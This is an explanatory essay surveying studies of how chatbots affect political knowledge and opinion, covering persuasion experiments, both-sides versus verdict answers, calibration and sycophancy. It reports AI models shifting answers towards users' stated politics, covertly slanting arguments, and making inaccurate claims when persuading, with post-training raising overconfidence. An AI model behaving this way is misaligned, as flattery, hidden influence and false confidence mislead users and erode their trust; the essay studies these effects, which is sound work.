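Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, tested whether looking up political issues with a chatbot leaves people better or worse informed. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025) reports their randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain. In the main trial, 1,147 participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots, and rated the statements again.

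Both groups learned something. Among chatbot users, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. For search users, the rise was 0.08 and the fall was 0.10. Chatbot users also finished slightly sooner, in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the two methods increased knowledge equally, but their data don't quite establish that. They had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction, in the units of their statistical model, as negligible. The estimated difference was 0.02, but the plausible range ran from −0.09 to 0.13. The whole benefit of researching a topic was only 0.26 in the same units, so one method could have been noticeably better than the other. The trial provides much stronger evidence that chatbots don't leave people badly misinformed.

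In another trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to flatter users' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side, using only accurate information. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned compared with ordinary GPT-4o. One-sided answers may therefore do little harm to factual knowledge if the facts in them are true. Users could still get a distorted impression of the overall balance of evidence, which a list of true and false statements would mostly fail to measure.

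The trials did not compare both-sides answers with answers that gave a verdict, or measure whether participants felt able to work out who was right. Participants did rate their trust in politicians, experts, the media and AI, and those ratings changed in much the same way whichever method people used. But a person can trust experts as much as before, know a few more facts about immigration, and still not know which party's account of it to believe.

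Some of the statements were also poor tests of knowledge about a dispute. One was that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates. The researchers classed this as false, but other researchers have made that claim, whatever the quality of their evidence. A chatbot that accurately reported the disagreement would have appeared to misinform its users.

Luettgau and colleagues' separate survey, taken just after Britain's 2024 election, addresses disengagement more directly. Among people who had used chatbots to learn about politics, 60% said this had made no difference to whether they intended to vote. Of the rest, 79% said it had encouraged them and 21% said it had discouraged them, so about 8% of these users reported being discouraged. People don't always know what influenced them, and the researchers did not ask whether the chatbot had given a verdict.

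## How an assistant's stated position affects users

A verdict can correct users' beliefs, as it did for Pingree's readers. But an assistant that gives verdicts will also lead some people to believe something false, or to take one side of a dispute that facts can't settle. The case for reticence depends largely on how strong this effect is.

### What persuasive conversations do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, examined what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments, British adults rated their agreement with statements on a political issue, discussed it with an AI model for about nine minutes, and rated the statements again. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. They tested 19 models on 707 issues, in more than 91,000 conversations.

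In the average condition, opinion moved 9.4 percentage points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. Among people who initially disagreed, it moved 15.2 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move those people 26.5 points.

Some participants only read a 200-word message from GPT-4o. The model was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive in conversation, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. The 7-point figure is probably the better estimate of the effect on someone who reads one answer and asks nothing more.

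The effects fade but can last for months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Someone who consults an assistant every week will hear its opinions more than once, but nobody yet knows whether repetition keeps the effect from fading.

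AI models can also change people's views of candidates. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The effects were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect in an ordinary campaign could be different.

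A model's slant can influence people who don't know about it. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues had people form opinions on unfamiliar political topics after talking to a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without telling them which they had. Participants tended to move towards their model's slant. GeekWire reports that the 299 participants were split almost evenly between Republicans and Democrats, and that one topic was covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. People probably have few firm opinions about covenant marriage, but that is also true of many subjects they ask assistants about.

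Most of these figures overstate the effect of a stated position, because the models had instructions to persuade. An assistant that says a small minimum wage rise would probably eliminate few jobs, and then answers the next question, isn't trying to persuade the user. An eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that this difference matters a lot. A chatbot that worked arguments about a universal basic income into ordinary conversations shifted opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 0.36 in another group. In a hypothetical ballot on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would change the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

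Many participants never saw the hidden arguments, but that explains only part of the gap. Among people who saw them because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The passages were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open attempt, so a brief opinion may have much less effect than a sustained argument. But these users had not asked about a basic income, and someone who asks an assistant which side is right is likely to pay more attention to the reply.

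### More persuasive models were often less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments also give a reason to worry about the accuracy of persuasive models. The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. The most effective was telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. But with that strategy, only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies.

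OpenAI's own training seems to have had a similar effect. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. In the most persuasive conditions overall, models made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. In the average condition, they made 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

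The inaccuracies don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes David Rand, one of the researchers: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A more likely explanation for the inaccuracies is that a model told to produce twenty facts for one side runs out of good ones.

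The 2026 contest with human persuaders also suggests that the amount of text matters. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models' advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up".

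Errors may also be more common in arguments for one party. In the election experiments, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, according to The Spokesman-Review. The researchers had told the models to be truthful. They checked the claims with another AI tool, which could account for some of the difference.

All this counts heavily against an assistant that argues a case at length. It counts less against one that states a view and gives two or three reasons, since such an assistant has less need to pad its argument. Developers who rewarded an assistant in training for convincing users would still risk making it less accurate, even if they wanted only to convince users of true things. When Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies, open models became 2.3 points more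 persuasive and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

### Influence without a verdict

An assistant can change users' opinions without stating one. A Yale team led by the sociologist Daniel Karell showed this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). The team gave 1,912 people summaries, from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, of two events in American history, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some of the GPT-4o summaries had its default framing, and others had a deliberately liberal or conservative one. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

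Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the average was 3.47 after the Wikipedia summaries, 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries, 3.67 after those with a liberal framing, and 3.36 after those with a conservative framing. Opinions were 0.14 standard deviations more liberal after the default summaries than after Wikipedia's, about half the effect of the deliberately liberal framing.

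The effect is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the liberal framing's effect. When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries made no detectable difference in any group. Wikipedia is also not a perfectly neutral standard. The experiment shows that two accurate accounts of the same strike can leave readers with different opinions, but the readers' answers can't establish which account was fairer.

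In a press release on AlphaGalileo, the researchers suggest that this small effect could compound for people who often use chatbots to look up facts. *Generating the Past*, an earlier paper from the same group (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), found that people remembered more facts from AI summaries than from human-written ones. Readers can evidently learn more from an account and also absorb its slant.

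A both-sides answer can also influence users, because someone has to choose which arguments to include, which to put first, and whether to write "estate tax" or "death tax". If the strongest argument on one side is missing, users can't tell from the layout, since each side still has a paragraph.

Chatbots that present both sides seem to influence users less than those that present only one. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid 2,922 people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented either a positive view of it or a balanced account of its pros and cons. Afterwards, people who had heard the positive view were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media than those who had heard the balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101. This is unusually direct evidence of the effect of balance, although the one-sided chatbot had been told to promote social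 media, not to assess it honestly. The comparison also doesn't show how much the balanced account itself changed opinions.

A stated position at least lets the user see that the assistant has one. People rated how strongly a chatbot was trying to persuade them. An openly persuasive conversation about a basic income scored 1.55 standard deviations higher than a conversation about something else, while the difference between hidden arguments and an ordinary chatbot was only 0.13. Users who read "I think the evidence favours this side" know what to question, but they get little warning when an assistant slants its choice of arguments.

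### Influence towards the truth

Influence can benefit a user who believes something false. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, made persuasion by chatbots look useful as well as dangerous. Others have since repeated the result. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, somewhat more than the effect of their own openly persuasive conversation about a basic income.

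The effect of talking to an AI depends on which side the model takes, and therefore on whether the developer has trained it to take the right one. These trials don't show that such conversations naturally lead people to the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper also cites later work by Costello and others in which models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

The same approach can correct more ordinary mistakes. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. In an initial survey, 93% believed at least one. In the experiment, 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about a claim they believed, and the researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists'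 view and stay truthful.

Among users who weren't warned about bias, average belief in the claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34.4% gave the claim up entirely. A both-sides answer would have given these users the economists' arguments without telling them that most economists accept those arguments. However, some of the six topics are more open to argument than others, and agreement among economists doesn't settle what a government should do about rents.

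Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. It reduced persuasion by 28%, and only 22.1% of the participants who saw it gave up the claim entirely. They stayed engaged in the conversation, writing and arguing more than people who had seen no warning.

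This finding gives an assistant a good reason to avoid taking positions on values, even if its developer cares mainly about facts. If it tells users that abortion should be legal, those who disagree may be harder to persuade later that a tax cut will not pay for itself. This is an inference, because the experiment tested a warning about the assistant, not an opinion from it. But the mechanism seems likely to be similar, since in both cases the user comes to see the assistant as being on the other side.

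There is less evidence that an assistant strengthens the opinions of users it agrees with. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, tested whether GPT-4 could do either and found that it only weakened them. If this is generally true, an assistant with a known leaning would weaken the views of users who disagree with it more than it would strengthen the views of those who agree.

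### What users think of assistants that take sides

People generally prefer political answers that don't seem slanted. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models, then collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, who compared the answers in pairs. According to Harrison, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

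The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, one of Google's models gave strong arguments from both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus. Without the instruction, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had called for abolition and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Respondents saw the neutral answers as less slanted and rated them higher for quality. They were also more inclined to trust these answers and to consider using the model, though interest in using it rose only modestly, and mainly among Republicans.

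The same pattern held without special instructions. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that respondents saw as unslanted. People evidently want more than an assistant that agrees with them.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, measured more directly how much approval an assistant loses by not taking the user's side. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on political issues, then had them rate AI answers to questions posted on Reddit. The both-sides answers had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged that people can reasonably disagree. The table shows average approval over 20 issues, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

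| Answer from GPT-5.4 | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 74 | 48 | 61 |
| Argues the liberal side | 47 | 75 | 61 |
| Gives both sides | 68 | 69 | 68.5 |
| Default answer | 60 | 72 | 66 |

Users most liked answers that argued their own side. Answers that gave both sides scored only about 6 points lower, while answers that argued the other side scored about 27 points lower. An assistant that doesn't know which side a user is on therefore does better by giving both, at least if the two groups are about the same size. Fairness ratings fell even less, by no more than 2% on average.

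Some participants objected strongly to both-sides answers, which the averages don't show. On abortion, approval among participants on the conservative side was 26% lower for the both-sides answer than for one that argued their case. A few participants complained that the assistant had invented a second side. One opponent of school vouchers wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin". One person praised Grok's default answer on gun control for stating its position immediately.

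Westwood and his colleagues recorded how slanted an answer seemed, and Stray and colleagues recorded whether people approved of it. Neither study measured accuracy or learning. Both teams also chose questions that depend mostly on values, where a both-sides answer omits no established fact. A developer can't learn from their results whether users would prefer balance on vaccines, or whether users should get it if they did. Hall himself told Harrison that what users see as neutral may not be correct, and that people might even perceive a plain factual tone as bias.

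Some evidence from newspapers goes against that fear. Readers in Pingree's study found a story slightly more credible when the reporter said which claims were true. But trust helps users only if the assistant deserves it. People who can't detect a model's inaccurate claims are worse off trusting it, even if its tone is fair.

Hidden influence can also damage an assistant's reputation. Users of the chatbot that covertly added arguments about a basic income were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they said they trusted it about as much as other participants did. This gives companies some commercial reason not to influence their users covertly.

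### When everyone hears the same mistake

Anthropic's worry about an assistant's outsized influence rests on an argument about shared errors. If eleven newspaper columnists each get 80% of factual questions right and make their mistakes independently, a majority will be correct on about 99% of questions. A public that reads all eleven, or hears them argue, can therefore do much better than any one columnist. If everyone instead consults one assistant that is right 80% of the time, there is no independent majority to correct its mistakes.

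If everyone relies on one assistant that is wrong on one question in five, each of its mistakes misleads everyone at once. Suppose instead that each person reads one of eleven columnists, who are wrong just as often but make their mistakes independently. The average person may be misled equally often in both cases, but with the columnists only about two of the eleven audiences are misled on a typical question, and they can learn better from the other nine. When everyone is misled together, the mistake is harder to notice, and if the question affects an election or a law, there may be no informed majority to vote the other way.

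Real columnists aren't independent. They read the same reports and one another's columns, so their errors only partly cancel. For numerical estimates, a standard formula shows how much. If *n* advisers are each typically wrong by an amount *s*, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is:

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Suppose 100 advisers estimate how many jobs a minimum wage rise would eliminate, and each is typically wrong by 10,000. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by only 1,000. If the correlation between any two advisers' errors is 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 7,100, and adding another thousand advisers would hardly reduce that error.

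Having several competing assistants therefore helps only if they make different mistakes, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. *AI's Political Architecture* calls it striking that people see nearly all the major models as leaning in the same direction. A lean on values is not a factual error, but developers who use similar data and training methods could easily produce assistants that share errors too. A user who asks a second assistant might then get the same mistake again instead of an independent check.

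The mistake could also be deliberate. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that if all sides in politics use the best models, power may pass to the companies that supply them, because those companies decide which positions a model will argue for. To gain the same influence through newspaper columnists, an owner would have to buy most of the newspapers.

But a mistaken default of presenting both sides also reaches everyone. The table compares the two defaults on 200 invented questions, assuming that users believe the verdicts and take a both-sides answer to mean that the question is open.

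| Questions | If the assistant always gives a verdict | If the assistant always gives both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 settled questions, on which the assistant is right 98 times | All users believe the wrong answer on 2 questions | All users think the question is open on 100 questions |
| 100 open questions, on which the assistant's best guess is right 60 times | All users believe the wrong answer on 40 questions | Users correctly think that all 100 questions are open |

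Believing a wrong answer is usually worse than thinking a settled question is open, but on the settled questions it would have to be 50 times as bad for the both-sides default to do less harm. On the open questions, the both-sides default does better, though an assistant that stated its doubts along with its best guess would mislead fewer people than the table suggests. Having more users increases the harm from choosing the wrong default, but it doesn't change which default does less harm for either kind of question, because it multiplies the harm in every cell.

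A false verdict may also be easier to correct than a misleading both-sides answer. A fact-checker can quote the verdict and show that it is wrong, and the company can then change the answer for everyone. "Some researchers disagree" is hard to refute because it is usually true. People can notice both-sides errors too, and Google quickly fixed Gemini's answer about Elon Musk and Hitler, but few such errors are as absurd as that one.

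The argument from scale is much stronger for disputes about values. An assistant's record of accuracy can't justify moving millions of people towards one view of the death penalty, and it can present both sides without misstating any fact. The danger in such disputes is more that fewer people will work out their own view than that everyone will be wrong.

One possible remedy is for companies to offer assistants with different political outlooks. Hall told Harrison that this would lower the stakes, because no company would seem to be dictating values to everyone. But he said people might then hear only what they already believe. The remedy would work poorly for settled facts, because a parent who distrusted vaccines could choose an assistant that would reinforce that distrust.

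## What a calibrated position requires

Stating doubts along with a best guess helps users only if the doubts are accurate and users understand them.

### Being calibrated and being useful

A calibrated assistant is right as often as its stated confidence implies. The table compares two invented assistants that each make 100 claims.

| Stated confidence | Claims made | True claims from a calibrated assistant | True claims from an overconfident assistant |
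|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| 75% | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| All claims | 100 | 78 | 64 |

When the overconfident assistant says 90%, it is right only 70% of the time. A user can't discover this from one answer, because even the calibrated assistant is wrong on four of its 40 claims at that level.

Calibration alone is not very useful. If half the claims in a set are true, someone who says "50%" to every one of them is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which are true. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the similar case of a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which answers to double-check. A useful assistant also has to be more confident about true claims than about false ones.

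### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Rahman and colleagues used in their debate experiment, takes both qualities into account. For each claim, let *p* be the stated probability and let *y* be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The score is the average of:

(*p* − *y*)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an assistant that says 50% scores 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. One that says 90% scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false, so if it is right 90% of the time, it averages 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

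If an assistant says 90% but is right less often than that, with probability *a*, its average squared error is 0.81 − 0.80*a*. Always saying 50% gives an error of 0.25, so the assistant that says 90% does better as long as it is right more than 70% of the time. In general, the break-even accuracy is halfway between 50% and the stated confidence, so it is 55% for claims made with 60% confidence and 62.5% for claims made with 75%.

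The overconfident assistant in the table is exactly at the break-even point in every row. It is right on 64 of its 100 claims, yet it scores 0.25, the same as if it had said 50% every time. It would have scored 0.23 by saying 64% every time. The calibrated assistant scores 0.16.

Exaggerating confidence never improves the expected score. If 80% of a group of claims are true, the average penalty is 0.16 for saying 80%, 0.17 for saying 90%, and 0.20 for claiming certainty. The penalty for saying 50% is 0.25, so an assistant with a good record is penalized more for saying 50% than for being somewhat overconfident.

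This does not prove that a both-sides answer is worse than a stated view, because a both-sides answer gives no probability and so is not a forecast of 50%. Readers will interpret it in different ways. A parent who was nearly certain that vaccines don't cause autism may become a little less certain but stay well above 50%, while another reader may learn a good argument and reach a better judgement than the assistant's.

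The score also doesn't account for how serious an error is. An assistant that is wrongly 90% sure that a rash is harmless gets the same 0.81 penalty as one that is wrongly 90% sure of a film's release date. A patient may reasonably see a doctor about a 10% risk, so an assistant has to mention some possibilities it thinks are unlikely.

Value questions have no outcome to score, and some factual questions are hard to score too. Nobody can observe how many jobs a city would have had without its minimum wage rise, so anyone scoring a forecast of the rise's effect on jobs has to rely on later studies, which may disagree.

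### How well current models do

Recent models are often overconfident, especially on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on harder questions, such as logic problems from law school admission tests, and underconfident on easier ones, such as questions about science and reading passages.

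Michael and colleagues also asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die. The models then gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers could check against official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

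The five models marketed for reasoning did much better on this task than the six ordinary chat models. Across all the age questions, the reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%. For the chat models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%.

Newer models vary even more. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 four-option questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in the right place, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026. Lower scores are better, and guessing every answer with 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper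 model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.367. Two assistants from the same company can therefore both say "90%" and deserve very different amounts of trust.

On research-level problems, a strong model's forecasts of its own success were far too high to be useful as probabilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) let ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, each of which it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. They dropped 13 because someone had already solved them or the wording was flawed. On the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, considerably worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by forecasting 50% for every problem.

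The forecasts were still informative. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, and only five of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the list to decide which problems to try first, though not to predict how many would be solved. Asking a model to pick the problems it rates as promising also tends to select its overestimates, and predicting one's own success differs from judging whether a claim is true. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about stated confidence on open questions, where nobody knows the answer yet and users most need to know how sure the assistant is.

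Developers publish little that would help users judge how well calibrated a model is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the technical reports or model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none reported calibration. To measure it on most of the standard tests in those documents, developers would need only a stated confidence for each answer. An essay on economic policy is harder to score because it contains many claims and has no single correct wording.

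### What training does to confidence

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it to behave as an assistant, a stage called *post-training* that often damages calibration.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and grouping the answers by meaning. If 70% of the answers amount to "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. Base models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, among others, were well calibrated in this sense when they answered in a word or a sentence. The paper suggests that this is a by-product of learning to predict text. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could predict better by moving some of that probability elsewhere, and training tends to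 find such easy improvements. Models were no longer well calibrated after post-training with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, or when they reasoned step by step before answering.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. Formatting the questions as a chat widened the gap by another 2.7 points.

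These models also reported more confidence in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The researchers placed identical answers in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation and had the models rate their confidence in words from "very low" to "very high". Converted to percentages, confidence averaged about 27 points higher for the answers in the assistant's part. A developer could use this by having the model assess its draft as if a user had written it, which reduced overconfidence in the experiments.

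Scoring practices probably contribute to poor calibration. Most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance. But post-training need not ruin calibration. The best models in ConfidenceBench had been post-trained, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further training on example answers restored calibration in Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning had degraded it.

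### Whether the stated view bends towards the user's

Suppose an assistant tells one user that a claim is 80% likely and another that it is 40% likely, only because the second user sounded doubtful. Unless the doubt is evidence, as a specialist's might be, at least one number is not the assistant's best estimate. Researchers call such deference *sycophancy*. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes changing a judgement to suit the user from merely sounding agreeable. An assistant can tell a worried parent that the worry is understandable and still give the same answer about vaccines it would give anyone else.

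In the comparison of 21 models that FAPESP reported, all of them shifted towards the user's politics. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* that the shift has at least two causes. They gave 13 models, including o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, short news items with evidence for both sides of a policy question. Some prompts added the user's opinion, some the user's political group, and some both. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, rated the replies from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

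Most models moved towards the stated opinion. Llama-3.3-70B's replies to right-leaning and left-leaning opinions differed by 10.3 points, while Qwen3-32B's differed by only 1.1. Kimi K2.5 moved 5.2 points the opposite way. But when the prompt gave only the user's political group, all 13 models moved towards the views they associated with that group, and Kimi moved the most, by 15.8 points. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have made Kimi look resistant. The models that deferred least to opinions tended to defer most to group labels.

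Fu and colleagues gave models a user's background and asked them to write an opinion on the news item for that user. Some models may have treated this as a request to tailor the reply, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of a user mentioning their politics in passing. It also measured political lean, not confidence in a factual claim. Still, an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may already have information about users' politics, and users could easily miss a shift in its answers that they did nothing to prompt.

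The wording of a question matters too. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that six models deferred more the more certain the user sounded. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. The effect nearly disappeared when the models first had to work out what they would have answered if the user had assumed the opposite. They still responded to real evidence.

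### From the model's confidence to the user's

A well-calibrated model can still leave its users overconfident, because users see only its words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers could read the internal confidence of the models (GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) from the probabilities each model gave to possible answers.

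With ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers described "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know" (UC Irvine, 2025). Given one correct and one incorrect answer, a model's internal confidence was higher for the correct one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the correct one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

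The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People accustomed to more accurate answers might expect higher accuracy, which could explain some of the overestimation, but not people's difficulty in telling which answers were right.

In a second set of experiments, answers began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although longer explanations made people no better at spotting errors. A developer who trains an assistant to write longer answers may therefore make users trust it more without good reason.

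When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates of its accuracy improved considerably, but their own answers did not. Most lacked the knowledge to do better than the model, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps mainly if the person can then check elsewhere, for example by using a search engine or asking a doctor. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites other experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty did improve people's accuracy.

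A hesitant tone alone may achieve little, because hedges have to appear where the errors are. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether a partner had placed a puzzle piece correctly. After generic messages, they rated right and wrong placements as equally likely to be correct. After more detailed messages with hedges, they rated right placements 27.7 points higher than wrong ones on a 100-point scale. In an exploratory "self-hedged" condition, the messages sounded just as unsure, but the difference was only 8.8 points.

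Models also use words for uncertainty differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", and compared them with how models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 used the same expressions. The models often attached much less uncertainty to words like "possible" than people do. If an assistant wrote "possible" about claims that were true 85% of the time, its readers would be far too doubtful. Developers can correct this by counting how often the claims with each word turn out true. They can also have the assistant put a number beside the word.

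### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A company might avoid numbers like "80%" for fear that users will prefer an assistant that sounds certain. Research on official statistics suggests that stating uncertainty precisely reduces trust only slightly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some read only a figure, such as a fall in British unemployment of 116,000. Others also read a range, "between 17,000 and 215,000", or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

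Across the four experiments, adding a range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and had no significant effect on trust in its source. The verbal statement reduced trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and in the source by 0.21. Results were similar for migration, a contested subject, regardless of people's views on immigration. In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real BBC News article saw the unemployment rate with or without a range, and the range had no detectable effect on their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

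*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with 10,519 people and COVID-19 statistics. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source. However, averages can hide disagreement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

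Communicators should also want people to trust an uncertain figure slightly less. A reader who had assumed the unemployment figure was exact should rely on it less after seeing such a wide range. More worryingly, van der Bles and colleagues found that people hardly distinguished between narrow and wide ranges when they had nothing to compare them with. Just calling a figure "estimated" did not make people see it as more uncertain.

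An assistant's "80%" differs from a statistician's range because it describes the assistant's own judgement, and users may doubt that it means anything. But the vague sentence in these experiments, which resembles the hedging that assistants often use, reduced trust the most and gave readers the least information. An assistant that writes "the evidence is uncertain" might do better to say how uncertain it is and whether that is unusual for the subject.

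### An answer on the minimum wage

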